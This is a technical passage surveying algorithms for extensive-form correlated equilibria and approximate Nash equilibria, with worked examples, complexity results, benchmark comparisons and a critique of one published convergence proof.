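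In a game tree, the mediator could hand each player a complete plan at the start. In *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2008), von Stengel and Forges proposed a more gradual version. The mediator puts each recommended move in a sealed envelope, which the player opens only on reaching the relevant information set. A player who disobeys gets no more envelopes. The plan is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE) if no player can gain by disobeying.

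The mediator has more freedom because the players know less when they decide. Every correlated equilibrium is also an extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), so the best EFCE is at least as good as the best correlated equilibrium.

### The correlation plan

The mediator draws a pair of pure strategies, one for each player, but a game tree has exponentially many such pairs. The correlation plan ξ is a shorter description of the mediator's distribution over them. Its entry ξ[σ₁, σ₂] is the probability that the drawn strategies include every move in player 1's sequence σ₁ and player 2's sequence σ₂.

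The plan ξ needs entries only for pairs of sequences whose last information sets can occur in the same play, plus the pairs in which one sequence is empty. In a version of Battleship that Farina and colleagues used as a benchmark, the players have about 15,000 and 47,000 sequences. A table of all pairs would have about 700 million entries, while ξ has 3.89 million.

For the two drivers, ξ consists of the four outcome probabilities and their row and column totals. We write the probabilities as WW, WG, GW and GG, with the first driver's move listed first.

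### Trigger agents

A player can disobey the mediator in many ways, so Farina and colleagues break disobedience into simple cases. A trigger agent follows every recommendation until the mediator recommends a particular action a at a particular information set I. From then on, it ignores the mediator and plays its own strategy y.

It is enough to check these agents because any player who disobeys must do so for a first time. The total gain from a deviation is the sum of the gains from all its possible first moments of disobedience, so if no single trigger is profitable, no combination is either.

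For a trigger s = (I, a), the gain over always obeying is

the sum over leaves z below I of u(z) · ξ(s; z) · y(z), minus the sum over leaves z below s of u(z) · ξ(z).

Here u(z) is the deviating player's payoff at z. ξ(s; z) is the probability that the mediator recommends s to this player and the moves leading to z to the other player. y(z) is the probability that the deviation strategy makes the player's own moves from I to z, and ξ(z) is the probability that the mediator recommends both players' moves to z. (The lemma as printed omits the leaves after action a from the first sum, but the derivation in the appendix includes them.)

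The first sum has the form ξᵀAy and the second has the form b·ξ, where A and b depend on the player and the trigger. The largest gain from any deviation is therefore

v*(ξ) = max over player i, trigger s and strategy y of (ξᵀA_{i,s} y − b_{i,s}·ξ).

For each fixed choice of i, s and y, the expression in brackets is linear in ξ, so v* is convex. The plan ξ is an EFCE exactly when v*(ξ) ≤ 0.

In the bridge game, each driver has two triggers, "wait" and "go". The last column gives the gains when the mediator draws each of the four outcomes with equal probability.

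| Deviation | Gain | At the uniform plan |
|---|---|---|
| First driver hears "wait" but goes | WW − 2·WG | −1/4 |
| Second driver hears "wait" but goes | WW − 2·GW | −1/4 |
| First driver hears "go" but waits | 2·GG − GW | 1/4 |
| Second driver hears "go" but waits | 2·GG − WG | 1/4 |

A trigger agent may also carry on as recommended, which gains 0. At the uniform plan, v* is therefore 1/4.

### The best deviation and its subgradient

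For a fixed trigger, finding the best y is an ordinary best-response calculation on the part of the tree below I, with the weights ξ(s; z) replacing the opponent's probabilities x(z). The program works up from the leaves, subtracts the value of obeying, and keeps the largest result over all triggers and both players. Farina and colleagues do all this in a single traversal. A leaf may contribute to many triggers, since each action at each information set on the way to it is a possible trigger for the player who moves there.

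Let i*, s* and y* attain the maximum. The subgradient is then

g = Ay* − b,

with A and b taken for player i* and trigger s*. The proof is the same as for f, since the deviator can keep the same trigger and strategy when the mediator changes the plan. Each entry of g compares what the deviation earns from an entry of the plan with what obedience would have earned.

At the uniform plan for the bridge game, one best deviation is for the first driver to wait after hearing "go". In the order WW, WG, GW, GG, the driver earns (0, 0, 6, 2) by deviating and (0, 0, 7, 0) by obeying, so g = (0, 0, −1, 2). A step of size 0.1, followed by projection onto the simplex, gives (0.275, 0.275, 0.375, 0.075). All four gains in the table are now negative, so one step has reached a correlated equilibrium. The second driver no longer has an incentive to disobey either, because the step made it less likely that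 both drivers hear "go".

### A minimum of zero, and a target for total payoff

The minimum of v* is 0 in every game. It can't be negative, because the deviator can choose a trigger at a player's last move and then take the recommended action anyway, which gains 0. The value 0 is always attained because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and no player gains by disobeying a mediator who draws each player's moves independently from that equilibrium.

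The current value v*(ξ) therefore measures how far the plan is from equilibrium, and the minimum needed for Polyak's step-size rule is known in advance.

A mediator usually wants a good equilibrium, not just any equilibrium. The plan found above gives the drivers 12 × 0.275 + 9 × 0.65 = 9.15 in total, well below the 10.5 that they could have. Farina and colleagues handle this by adding a target τ for the social welfare, the players' expected total payoff W(ξ). They let the deviator put a weight between 0 and 1 on the shortfall τ − W(ξ) and the rest on the gain from disobedience. The result is linear in this weight, so one of the two extremes is always best for the deviator, and the function becomes

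max(v*(ξ), τ − W(ξ)).

The total payoff W is linear in ξ, so the target adds only one linear piece. When the shortfall exceeds v*, the subgradient is the negative of W's gradient, and the step raises W. Otherwise, the step reduces the gain from disobedience.

The minimum is still 0 if some EFCE reaches the target, and positive otherwise. With a target of 12 in the bridge game, the best plan has WW = 0.8 and WG = GW = 0.1. The drivers then earn 11.4 in total, 0.6 short of the target, and each could gain 0.6 by going after hearing "wait". The mediator can test different targets to find the highest one that an equilibrium reaches. The same approach works for any concave goal, such as raising the payoff of the worse-off player.

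### Which games have a short description of ξ

The subgradient method projects onto a set of plans. For two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves, von Stengel and Forges proved that the row and column equations used for the projection, together with non-negative entries and a total probability of 1, describe this set exactly. The number of equations is polynomial in the size of the game tree.

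When chance gives the players private information, the row and column equations are no longer enough. Suppose each player privately sees a coin toss and then chooses 0 or 1. In one table, the choices always differ when both coins land heads and always match otherwise, and each player chooses 0 and 1 equally often. This table satisfies every row and column equation, but no mediator can produce it. If the choices match in the other three cases, player 1 must make the same choice after heads as after tails, and so must player 2. Their choices then also match when both coins land heads. A method that relied on these equations alone might therefore return recommendations that no one could carry out.

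If both players see the same coin, this conflict disappears, because the table no longer links one player's heads with the other's tails. Farina and Sandholm (2020) proved in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* that the equations are enough in every two-player game whose chance moves are public. Their proof covers a wider class, which they call triangle-free games, and an algorithm can check membership in polynomial time.

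Outside this class, finding the best EFCE can be hard. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) proves that in games with chance moves and any number of players, deciding whether an EFCE can reach a given total payoff is NP-complete. The paper also studies agent-form correlated equilibrium, in which players continue to receive recommendations after disobeying. In the table, "full" correlated equilibrium means Aumann's version, in which players receive all their recommendations at the start.

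| Type of equilibrium | Finding one | Finding the best, two players, no chance | Finding the best in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFCE | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Agent-form | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full | open | NP-hard | PSPACE-hard |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains NP. The middle column shows that even two-player games without chance moves become hard if the mediator keeps giving recommendations to a player who disobeys.

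### How a mediator keeps the peace

Farina and colleagues illustrate the mediator's influence with a small game of Battleship. Each player hides one ship on a three-cell board, and the players take turns firing, with two shots each. A player gains 1 point for sinking the other ship and loses 2 if their own is sunk, so each sinking lowers the total payoff by 1.

In the best Nash equilibrium, both players hide their ships and shoot at random, and both ships survive with probability 1/9. In the best EFCE, this probability rises to 5/18.

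| Outcome | Best Nash equilibrium | Best EFCE |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 sinks player 2 | 10/18 | 8/18 |
| Player 2 sinks player 1 | 6/18 | 5/18 |
| Both ships survive | 2/18 | 5/18 |
| Total payoff | −16/18 | −13/18 |

The mediator achieves this by recommending first shots that rarely or never hit. Player 1's first recommended shot hits with probability only 2/27, and player 2's never hits. By shooting elsewhere, player 1 would have an almost one-half chance of sinking the enemy ship, and player 2 would have a chance of exactly one half. But if that shot misses, the mediator tells the opponent where the deviating player's ship is.

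The threat is just strong enough to make player 2 indifferent between obeying and disobeying at the first shot. If player 2 obeys, player 1 sinks player 2's ship with probability 2/5 on the next turn. If the ship survives, player 2's last shot hits with probability 1/2. The expected payoff from obeying is therefore −2 × 2/5 + 3/5 × 1/2 = −1/2. Disobeying also gives 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = −1/2.

Player 1 is also indifferent about the second shot, since obeying gives 2/5 − 2 × 3/5 × 1/2 = −1/5 and disobeying gives 3/5 − 2 × 2/5 = −1/5. If the mediator made this shot hit any less often, player 1 would disobey. Both deviations are therefore active pieces of v* at the optimum.

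The second benchmark, the Sheriff game, shows another use of recommendations. A Smuggler secretly loads illegal items worth 5 each and offers the Sheriff a bribe of 0, 1 or 2 not to inspect the cargo. With a limit of five items and one round of bargaining, the best EFCE gives the Smuggler 2.28 and the Sheriff 1.26. With a second round, they get 8 and 2, although only the last bribe counts.

The first bribe works as a passcode. The mediator reveals the right amount only to a Smuggler who has loaded the recommended cargo. A Smuggler who loads anything else must guess the amount, and the Sheriff inspects if the guess is wrong.

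### The subgradient method against a commercial solver

Farina and colleagues ran the subgradient method on larger Battleship games, projecting onto one of three simpler sets at each step instead of the whole polytope of plans. They compared it with Gurobi, a commercial linear-programming solver. Replacing the inner maximum with its dual gives the linear program that von Stengel and Forges proposed, which Gurobi can solve directly.

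The table shows how long each method took to bring every violation below 10⁻¹, 10⁻² and 10⁻³. The violations are errors in the equations for ξ and gains from disobedience. The machine had 64 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Gurobi times are the best over several algorithms and three ways of writing the program.

| Board, shots each, ship length | Variables | Gurobi | Subgradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
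| 2×2, 3, 1 | 35,241 | 2 s, 2 s, 2 s | 1 s, 2 s, 3 s |
| 3×2, 3, 1 | 3.89 million | 3 min 6 s, 3 min 17 s, 3 min 24 s | 8 s, 34 s, 52 s |
| 3×2, 4, 2 | 111 million | out of memory | not reached in 6 hours |

With 3.89 million variables, the subgradient method was about 23 times as fast as Gurobi at the lowest accuracy, but only four times as fast at the highest. Gurobi spends most of its time preparing the problem and then needs only a few more seconds for each extra digit of accuracy. With 111 million variables, Gurobi ran out of memory after about 50 minutes, while the subgradient method took about an hour per iteration, mostly for the projections.

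The Sheriff game shows more clearly that the subgradient method loses its advantage at higher accuracy. On a version with 10 million variables, the subgradient method brought the error below 0.75 in about five minutes, while Gurobi took about half an hour. Gurobi needed only another minute to get below 0.5, but the subgradient method had not done so after an hour.

These times depend on a good step size, which Farina and colleagues found by trying different powers of ten. In later experiments they used 10⁻³ for the Battleship game with 3.89 million variables and 10⁻⁶ for one with 26.4 million, so a step size that works in one game may be useless in another. The method also had no known convergence bound, and its iterates may violate the equations for ξ, so a small v* does not prove that the mediator has a usable plan.

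### Regret minimisation without projections

The same four researchers soon overcame most of these problems. In *Efficient Regret Minimization Algorithm for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Farina, Ling and colleagues (2019) found an order for filling in ξ so that every equation holds automatically.

Take a game in which player 1 has one information set, player 2 has two, and every pair of sequences has an entry in ξ. The program fills in the table as follows:

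1. Split the total probability of 1 between player 1's actions, which gives the row totals.
2. Split each row total between player 2's actions, once for each of player 2's information sets.
3. Add up each column to get the column totals.

The order matters because if the program began with the column totals and split each between player 1's actions, it would compute the row totals twice, once from each of player 2's information sets, and the two results might disagree. Two-player games without chance moves always have a suitable order, which the program can find in polynomial time.

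Every split is a choice from a simplex, so the program can run a separate low-regret method at each one, as CFR does at each information set. On one player's sequence-form polytope, the construction gives CFR. The deviator runs a similar method, and the average plan approaches an EFCE as both players' average regrets shrink. Each iteration takes time proportional to the number of entries in ξ. Every iterate is a valid plan, and there is no step size to tune.

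On the game with 111 million variables, finding the order took 40 seconds with eight threads, and the whole algorithm used at most 2 gigabytes of memory. The algorithm made steady progress where both earlier methods had failed. On the game with 3.89 million variables, Gurobi still converged faster after its preparation.

Some games are so large that ξ does not fit in memory. For these games, *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2022) starts from a blueprint that recommends moves to the two players independently. The blueprint is the product of two sequence-form vectors, which take up far less space than ξ. The mediator then improves the recommendations only for the part of the game that play has reached. In Battleship, this gave a significantly higher total payoff than the blueprint.

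### Learning the best equilibrium

When the game has private chance moves or more than two players, ξ is again hard to describe. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and Celli, 2022) gives two methods for this case. The first represents the plans by a graph and works well when a parameter of the game's information structure is small. The second builds the mediator's plan from a growing collection of simpler plans and works better when the parameter is large.

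Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, extended the contest between mediator and deviator to any number of players. Their mediator maximises

W(ξ) − λ × (the sum of the players' largest gains from disobeying).

If the multiplier λ is large enough, the mediator loses more from disobedience than it gains, and the best plan is an optimal equilibrium. In the bridge game, this happens once λ exceeds 3/4. Below that, the mediator does best to tell both drivers to wait every time, even though each could gain 1 by going.

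For a fixed λ, this is a zero-sum game, so CFR and similar methods can solve it. But the required λ is usually unknown and may be large, so the algorithm increases λ with the planned number of iterations T. The average plan then converges to the set of optimal equilibria at a rate of T^(−1/4), or T^(−1/2) if the players predict each other's next moves. The last iterate also provably converges at a rate of T^(−1/4).

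Their second method uses the target τ from the 2019 subgradient paper. It finds the best target by binary search, solving a zero-sum game for each value it tries. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs in these games stay between −2 and 2. Learning with neural networks works much better with this narrow range than with the large payoffs a big λ creates.

The table compares the first method with linear programming for finding the EFCE that maximizes total payoff, or player 1's payoff in zero-sum games. Each method had an hour to get within 1% of the game's payoff range.

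| Game | Nodes | Linear program | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em variant | 12,688 | 21 min 25 s | 7 s |
| Battleship | 254,239 | 3 min 40 s | 45 s |
| Sheriff | 712,552 | over an hour | 3 min 34 s |
| Battleship | 1,420,639 | over an hour | 10 min 48 s |
| Sheriff | 1,303,177 | over an hour | over an hour |

The learning times are the fastest over several parameter settings and exclude the time spent on the others, which makes the method look somewhat faster than it is. Even so, the times on the Leduc variant differ by a factor of almost 200.

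### Exact algorithms and stronger deviations

Huang and von Stengel (2008) proved that one exact EFCE, not necessarily a good one, can be found in polynomial time in games with any number of players and chance moves. They adapted a method called "ellipsoid against hope", which in practice does not scale beyond very small games. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives a simpler version that also protects against more kinds of disobedience. The deviator can apply any linear map from strategies to strategies, which includes trigger agents' deviations as a special case.

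For this larger class, even the mediator's best response to a given deviation is NP-hard to find. Farina and Pipis get round this with a response that is merely good enough:

1. For any deviation that the deviator proposes, compute for each player a strategy that the deviation leaves unchanged, known as a fixed point. If the mediator draws the recommendations independently from these strategies, the deviation gains nothing.
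2. Use the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, to search for a deviation that gains against every plan. No such deviation exists, so the search fails after polynomially many steps, but it leaves behind a list of the mediator's responses.
3. Solve a small linear program to find a mixture of these responses against which no deviation gains.

Players can also approximately reach this kind of equilibrium by learning. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) gives an algorithm whose total regret against linear deviations is of order d√T after T rounds in d dimensions. No algorithm can improve on this order once T is at least of order d⁴.

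Full correlated equilibrium requires protection against every deviation, including non-linear ones. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) describes existing polynomial-time methods for deviations that depend linearly on polynomially many features of a strategy, such as low-degree polynomials. It also describes methods that handle every deviation. These run in polynomial time for any fixed error ε, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially in 1/ε.

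Anagnostides and colleagues proved that better learning algorithms can't fix this. In some game trees, a learner needs exponentially many rounds to bring its average regret against all deviations below a certain inverse polynomial in d, however much computation it does in each round. They also showed that in games whose strategy sets are arbitrary polytopes, finding a correlated equilibrium that mixes only polynomially many outcomes is, at very high accuracy, at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For ordinary game trees, it is still unknown whether a method not based on learning could find a full correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

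## Nash equilibrium in general-sum and multiplayer games

The mediator's problem is convex because a mediator can correlate the players' moves. In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, so the probability of a joint outcome is the product of their separate probabilities. These products make the problem nonconvex in most games outside the two-player zero-sum case. A subgradient method can still compute best responses, take subgradient steps and project back onto the feasible set, but it may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

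### The sum of the players' regrets

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be a strategy profile, with one strategy for each player, and let uᵢ(x) be player i's expected payoff. Player i's regret is the most that player could gain by deviating alone:

εᵢ(x) = max over z of uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The function to minimise is the sum of the regrets,

Φ(x) = ε₁(x) + … + εₙ(x).

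It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. The largest single regret always lies between Φ/n and Φ.

In a two-player zero-sum game, u₁(x) + u₂(x) = 0, so the players' own payoffs cancel and leave

Φ(x) = max over z of u₁(z, x₂) + max over z of u₂(x₁, z).

The first term is a maximum of linear functions of x₂ and the second is a maximum of linear functions of x₁, so Φ is convex. Φ is the duality gap that the zero-sum methods reduce.

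In other games the payoffs do not cancel. Suppose two players each choose one of two actions, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If they play the first action with probabilities p and q, then

Φ = max(p, 1 − p) + max(q, 1 − q) − 2(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

With p = q, this is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.25 at p = 0.75 and 0 at p = 1. It is therefore not convex, since a convex function that is 0 at 0.5 and at 1 cannot be positive in between. The minimisers of a convex function always form a convex set, but this game has three separate equilibria: both players always choose the first action, both always choose the second, or both mix evenly.

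With three or more players, the zero-sum property no longer guarantees that Φ is convex. We can add a third player to the matching game who has only one action and pays the other two whatever they win. The payoffs now add up to zero, but Φ is unchanged because the third player cannot deviate. If all three players have more than one action, even the best-reply terms can be nonconvex, because max over z of u₁(z, x₂, x₃) contains products of x₂ and x₃.

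Polymatrix games avoid this second problem. Each player chooses one strategy and uses it in separate two-player games against several neighbours, and the player's payoff is the sum over these games. Every best-reply term is then a maximum of linear functions of the others' strategies, so Φ is convex whenever all the players' payoffs add up to zero. This is consistent with Cai and Daskalakis's result that zero-sum games on networks have polynomial-time algorithms, which Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues cite in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*.

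### Subgradients without convexity

An ordinary subgradient at x defines a linear function that touches the graph at x and never rises above it. A non-convex function may have no subgradient at x. In the 1970s Frank Clarke proposed a substitute that depends only on the function near x. It is the set of all limits of gradients at differentiable points approaching x, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For a convex function, this set contains exactly the ordinary subgradients.

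A program can compute a Clarke subgradient of Φ much as before. It finds a best response bⱼ for every player j, holds these responses fixed, and differentiates. For player i, the result is

gᵢ = the sum over j of the gradient, with respect to xᵢ, of uⱼ(bⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − uⱼ(x).

When j = i, the best-reply term does not depend on xᵢ, so this part of a step against gᵢ pushes toward a higher payoff for player i. The terms with j ≠ i push toward reducing what the other players could gain by deviating, which can conflict with raising player i's payoff.

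Suppose two partners each choose to work or to rest, with these payoffs:

| | Work | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0 |
| Rest | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Working always pays more than resting, so the only equilibrium is for both to work. If p and q are the probabilities of resting, the regrets are p(1 − 0.8q) and q(1 − 0.8p), and

Φ = p + q − 1.6pq.

When both partners always rest, Φ is 0.4. If the first partner starts working 10% of the time, that partner's regret falls from 0.2 to 0.18, but the other's rises from 0.2 to 0.28 because they now have more to gain from working, so Φ rises to 0.46. If both start working 10% of the time, Φ rises to 0.504. The worst outcome in the game is therefore a strict local minimum of Φ, even though each partner would do better by working, whatever the other does.

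The first step of the convergence proof for convex functions fails here. At p = q = 0.9, both entries of the gradient are 1 − 1.6 × 0.9 = −0.44, so a step against the gradient makes both partners rest more and moves them away from the only equilibrium. If both partners start with the same probability of resting, descent with small steps reaches the equilibrium when that probability is below 0.625, but ends with both always resting when it is above 0.625.

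A point x is stationary if some Clarke subgradient g satisfies g·(z − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible z. For a convex function this condition guarantees a minimum, but for Φ it only means that no feasible direction gives a first-order decrease. In the matching game, p = q = 0.75 is also stationary, but it is a saddle point of Φ, which falls if both probabilities move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. General theory guarantees only that subgradient methods approach stationary points of functions like Φ, which become convex when a large enough multiple of ‖x‖² is added.

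A better choice of steps is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether, because finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and, separately, Chen, Deng and Teng proved. PPAD is a class of problems that always have solutions, but most researchers believe there is no general polynomial-time algorithm for finding them.

### Descent on the larger regret

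Researchers have therefore asked how small a regret a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. They scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and call a profile an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

Tsaknakis and Spirakis (2007), in *An Optimization Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, introduced descent to this problem. They minimise r(x, y), the larger of the two players' regrets, where x and y are now the strategies of players 1 and 2. This function is convex in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x, but not in both together. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, describe the descent in three steps:

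1. Make the regrets equal, by changing only the strategy of the player with the larger regret. A linear program does this without raising r.
2. Choose targets x′ and y′ that minimise a number γ, subject to one constraint for each player's best replies:
   - γ ≥ u₁(i, y′) − u₁(x, y′) − u₁(x′, y) + u₁(x, y) for every best reply i to y;
   - γ ≥ u₂(x′, j) − u₂(x′, y) − u₂(x, y′) + u₂(x, y) for every best reply j to x.
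3. If γ is at least r − δ, stop. Otherwise move a fraction δ/(δ + 2) of the way to the targets and repeat.

The difference γ − r is the rate at which r changes as the players start to move towards the targets. Because the linear program accounts for all the tied best replies of both players, it finds the steepest descent direction, which a single subgradient might miss. Fasoulakis and colleagues later adapted this step to the duality gap of zero-sum games. Proving a polynomial bound on the number of iterations also requires including replies within δ of the best.

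The dual of the linear program shows how bad a stationary point can be. Its solution consists of a mixture w of player 1's best replies to y, a mixture z of player 2's best replies to x, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1 that divides attention between the players. If δ is negligible, duality gives, for every x′ and y′,

r(x, y) ≤ ρ[u₁(w, y′) − u₁(x, y′) − u₁(x′, y) + u₁(x, y)] + (1 − ρ)[u₂(x′, z) − u₂(x′, y) − u₂(x, y′) + u₂(x, y)].

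Setting x′ = x and y′ = z makes the second bracket zero and gives r ≤ ρλ, where λ = u₁(w, z) − u₁(x, z). Setting x′ = w and y′ = y makes the first bracket zero and gives r ≤ (1 − ρ)μ, where μ = u₂(w, z) − u₂(w, y). For any ρ, the smaller of these bounds is at most λμ/(λ + μ). Since λ and μ are at most 1, the regret at a stationary point is at most ½.

*On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-by-two game that reaches this limit. Its regrets are the same as those of the two partners if a partner who works alone earns 0.5 instead of 0.2. When both partners go from never working to working with a small probability s, each regret falls only from ½ to (1 − s²)/2. This decrease is second-order in s, so the linear program, which includes only first-order changes, finds no improvement.

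### From 0.3393 to 0.3095

The pair (w, z) is another candidate besides the stationary pair. If λ and μ are large, both players earn high payoffs at (w, z), so neither can gain much by deviating. In the example of the two partners, w and z are both "always work", λ = μ = 1, and (w, z) is the equilibrium that descent alone did not reach.

In general, Tsaknakis and Spirakis compare the stationary pair with a mixture. If λ ≥ μ, player 2 plays z, and player 1 plays w with probability 1/(1 + λ − μ) and x otherwise. Neither regret then exceeds

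(1 − μ)/(1 + λ − μ).

The case λ < μ is symmetric. The smaller of the two candidates' regret bounds is largest when μ ≈ 0.583 and λ ≈ 0.813, where both bounds are about 0.3393. The algorithm therefore guarantees a regret of at most 0.3393 + δ for any δ > 0, in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/δ.

This analysis is tight. Chen and colleagues constructed a three-by-three game with a stationary point from which the algorithm returns strategies with a regret of 0.3393, even though the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium. Like the partners, both players use strictly dominated actions at the stationary point.

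Such failures seem to be rare in practice. In experiments on games built to defeat the algorithm, Chen and colleagues found that random starting points almost never led to the bad stationary point. In most of the larger games, slightly perturbing that point let descent reach a much better one, so they recommend perturbing a poor solution and continuing. However, some of the bad points were stable under perturbation, so this remedy does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Fictitious play also did well on these games, with a median regret of about 0.001.

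Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis lowered the guarantee to 1/3 + δ by changing only what happens after the descent. Most cases already satisfied this bound:

- If λ or μ is at most ½, the regret at the stationary point is at most ½/(1 + ½) = 1/3.
- If both are at most 2/3, it is at most (λ + μ)/4, which is again no more than 1/3.
- If both are at least 2/3, each player earns at least 2/3 at (w, z), so neither can gain more than 1/3.

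In the remaining case, one of the two numbers is between 1/2 and 2/3 and the other is above 2/3. When λ is the smaller, the algorithm computes player 1's best reply to an equal mixture of y and z and uses it to build better candidates. Chen and colleagues showed that this analysis is also tight.

Tsaknakis and Spirakis suspected that getting below 1/3 would take a radically different approach, perhaps a randomised one. In October 2026, Li and Li reached about 0.30954 + δ with a deterministic algorithm that begins with the same descent (*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*). OpenAI's Codex proposed the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee.

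The new algorithm starts from the four strategies x, y, w and z and builds five candidate pairs. For four of them, it repeatedly fixes one player's strategy and uses a linear program to find the other player's strategy that minimizes the larger of the two regrets. The dual of this program gives another strategy, which starts the next round. For the fifth candidate, the algorithm searches for the best pair in which player 1 mixes x with w and player 2 mixes y with z. It then returns the candidate with the lowest regret. Unlike a best reply, which accounts for only one player's payoff, each of these steps balances both players' regrets, which gives the proof more inequalities to combine.

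### Symmetric games without descent

A game is symmetric if the players have the same actions and each earns Uᵢⱼ from playing i against j. In the same month, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) obtained an even lower guarantee for these games by solving a series of zero-sum games.

In the first zero-sum game, one player picks a pair of actions (i, j), the other picks an action k, and the first wins Uᵢₖ − Uₖⱼ. Let v be its value. If both players of the original game use the second player's optimal strategy, neither can gain more than v by deviating. The first player's optimal strategy is a distribution over pairs. Let a be its distribution over i and b its distribution over j. By optimality,

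aᵀUeₖ − eₖᵀUb ≥ v for every action k,

where eₖ is the pure strategy k. Averaging this inequality over k with the probabilities in a gives aᵀUa ≥ aᵀUb + v, and averaging with those in b gives aᵀUb ≥ v. A player who uses a against a therefore earns at least 2v and can gain at most 1 − 2v by deviating. The smaller of v and 1 − 2v is never more than 1/3.

To improve the guarantee, Jaillet and Farina repair a when v is too large. They list the best and nearly best replies to the current strategy and solve a zero-sum game restricted to these actions. Either this game directly yields a good enough equilibrium, or its solution yields a strategy they can mix in to limit the payoffs of the listed replies. One repair lowers the guarantee to about 0.323, at most 13 repairs lower it to 0.3, and with further repairs it approaches 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.2929. Every optimisation in the algorithm is a zero-sum game,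 so convex methods such as subgradient descent can approximate its solution.

### More than two players

Guarantees for general games weaken as the number of players grows. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis cite a conversion that turns a guarantee of α for k players into 1/(2 − α) for k + 1 players. Starting from 1/3 for two players, this gives 0.6 for three players and 5/7 for four, and it approaches the trivial guarantee of 1 as more players are added. Li and Li report that LegoNE, a framework for designing approximate-equilibrium algorithms from building blocks, has since reduced the three-player guarantee to 0.5 + δ.

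Polymatrix games are again easier. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues adapted the descent of Tsaknakis and Spirakis to these games, and their method guarantees a regret of 0.5 + δ for any number of players. They found no obvious way to equalise many players' regrets or to construct a second candidate, so they left out both steps and proved that the descent alone reaches the bound. Since a two-player game is also a polymatrix game, the example of the partners with the 0.5 payoff shows that no better bound holds for stationary points alone.

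Other methods do better in polymatrix games where every player has only two actions. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) lowers the regret guarantee for these games from 1/5 to 0.191, and cites a proof that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any constant regret below about 0.088.

| Games | Method | Guaranteed regret |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | Tsaknakis and Spirakis | 0.3393 + δ |
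| Two players | Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis | 1/3 + δ |
| Two players | Li and Li | 0.3095 + δ |
| Two players, symmetric | Jaillet and Farina | 0.2929 + δ |
| Three players | LegoNE | 0.5 + δ |
| Polymatrix, any number of players | Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues | 0.5 + δ |

### NashD and its convergence proof

A simpler approach is to run descent on Φ and see how low it gets. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2020) do this for games in which all players move once, simultaneously, in *Approximating N-Player Nash Equilibrium through Gradient Descent* (a conference paper, posted online in 2025). They make the game zero-sum by adding a fictitious player with one action, whose payoff is minus the sum of the other players' payoffs. Their distance measure, NashD, is the sum of every player's best-reply value. The fictitious player's term subtracts the real players' payoffs, so NashD equals Φ.

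The algorithm takes its steps on softmax scores, as exploitability descent did in its experiments, so it needs no projection.

Wang and colleagues state that the method converges at a rate of 1/T if every player's payoff is a convex function of the strategies. This condition excludes almost every game of interest. When two players change their strategies at once, the second derivative of a payoff comes entirely from the product of the two changes, so it changes sign if one player reverses direction. A convex function cannot have a negative second derivative in any direction, so the product terms must all be zero. Each payoff is then a sum of separate functions, one for each player's strategy, and every player's best action is the same whatever the others do.

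The convexity proof needs a weaker assumption, because it uses each player's payoff only with that player's own action held fixed. This is enough for two-player zero-sum games, where we already know Φ is convex. In the matching game, however, neither Φ nor the fictitious player's payoff, −2(pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)), is convex.

Another claim in the proof is that the gradient of NashD is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance between two points. This is false at every kink. In the matching game with q fixed, the slope of Φ with respect to p jumps by 2 as p passes 0.5, even between points that are arbitrarily close together. The error comes from using the same best response to compare the gradients at two points, although the best response may change between them.

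Matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they don't, is a counterexample to the theorem. Its Φ = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1| is convex, but descent with a constant step usually jumps back and forth across the minimum forever. For convex functions with kinks, subgradient descent is guaranteed to get within order 1/√T of the minimum value after T steps, provided the steps shrink or the strategies are averaged. For general games, there is no proof that NashD descent reaches an equilibrium. The theorem also covers only steps on the probabilities, whereas the algorithm updates the softmax scores.

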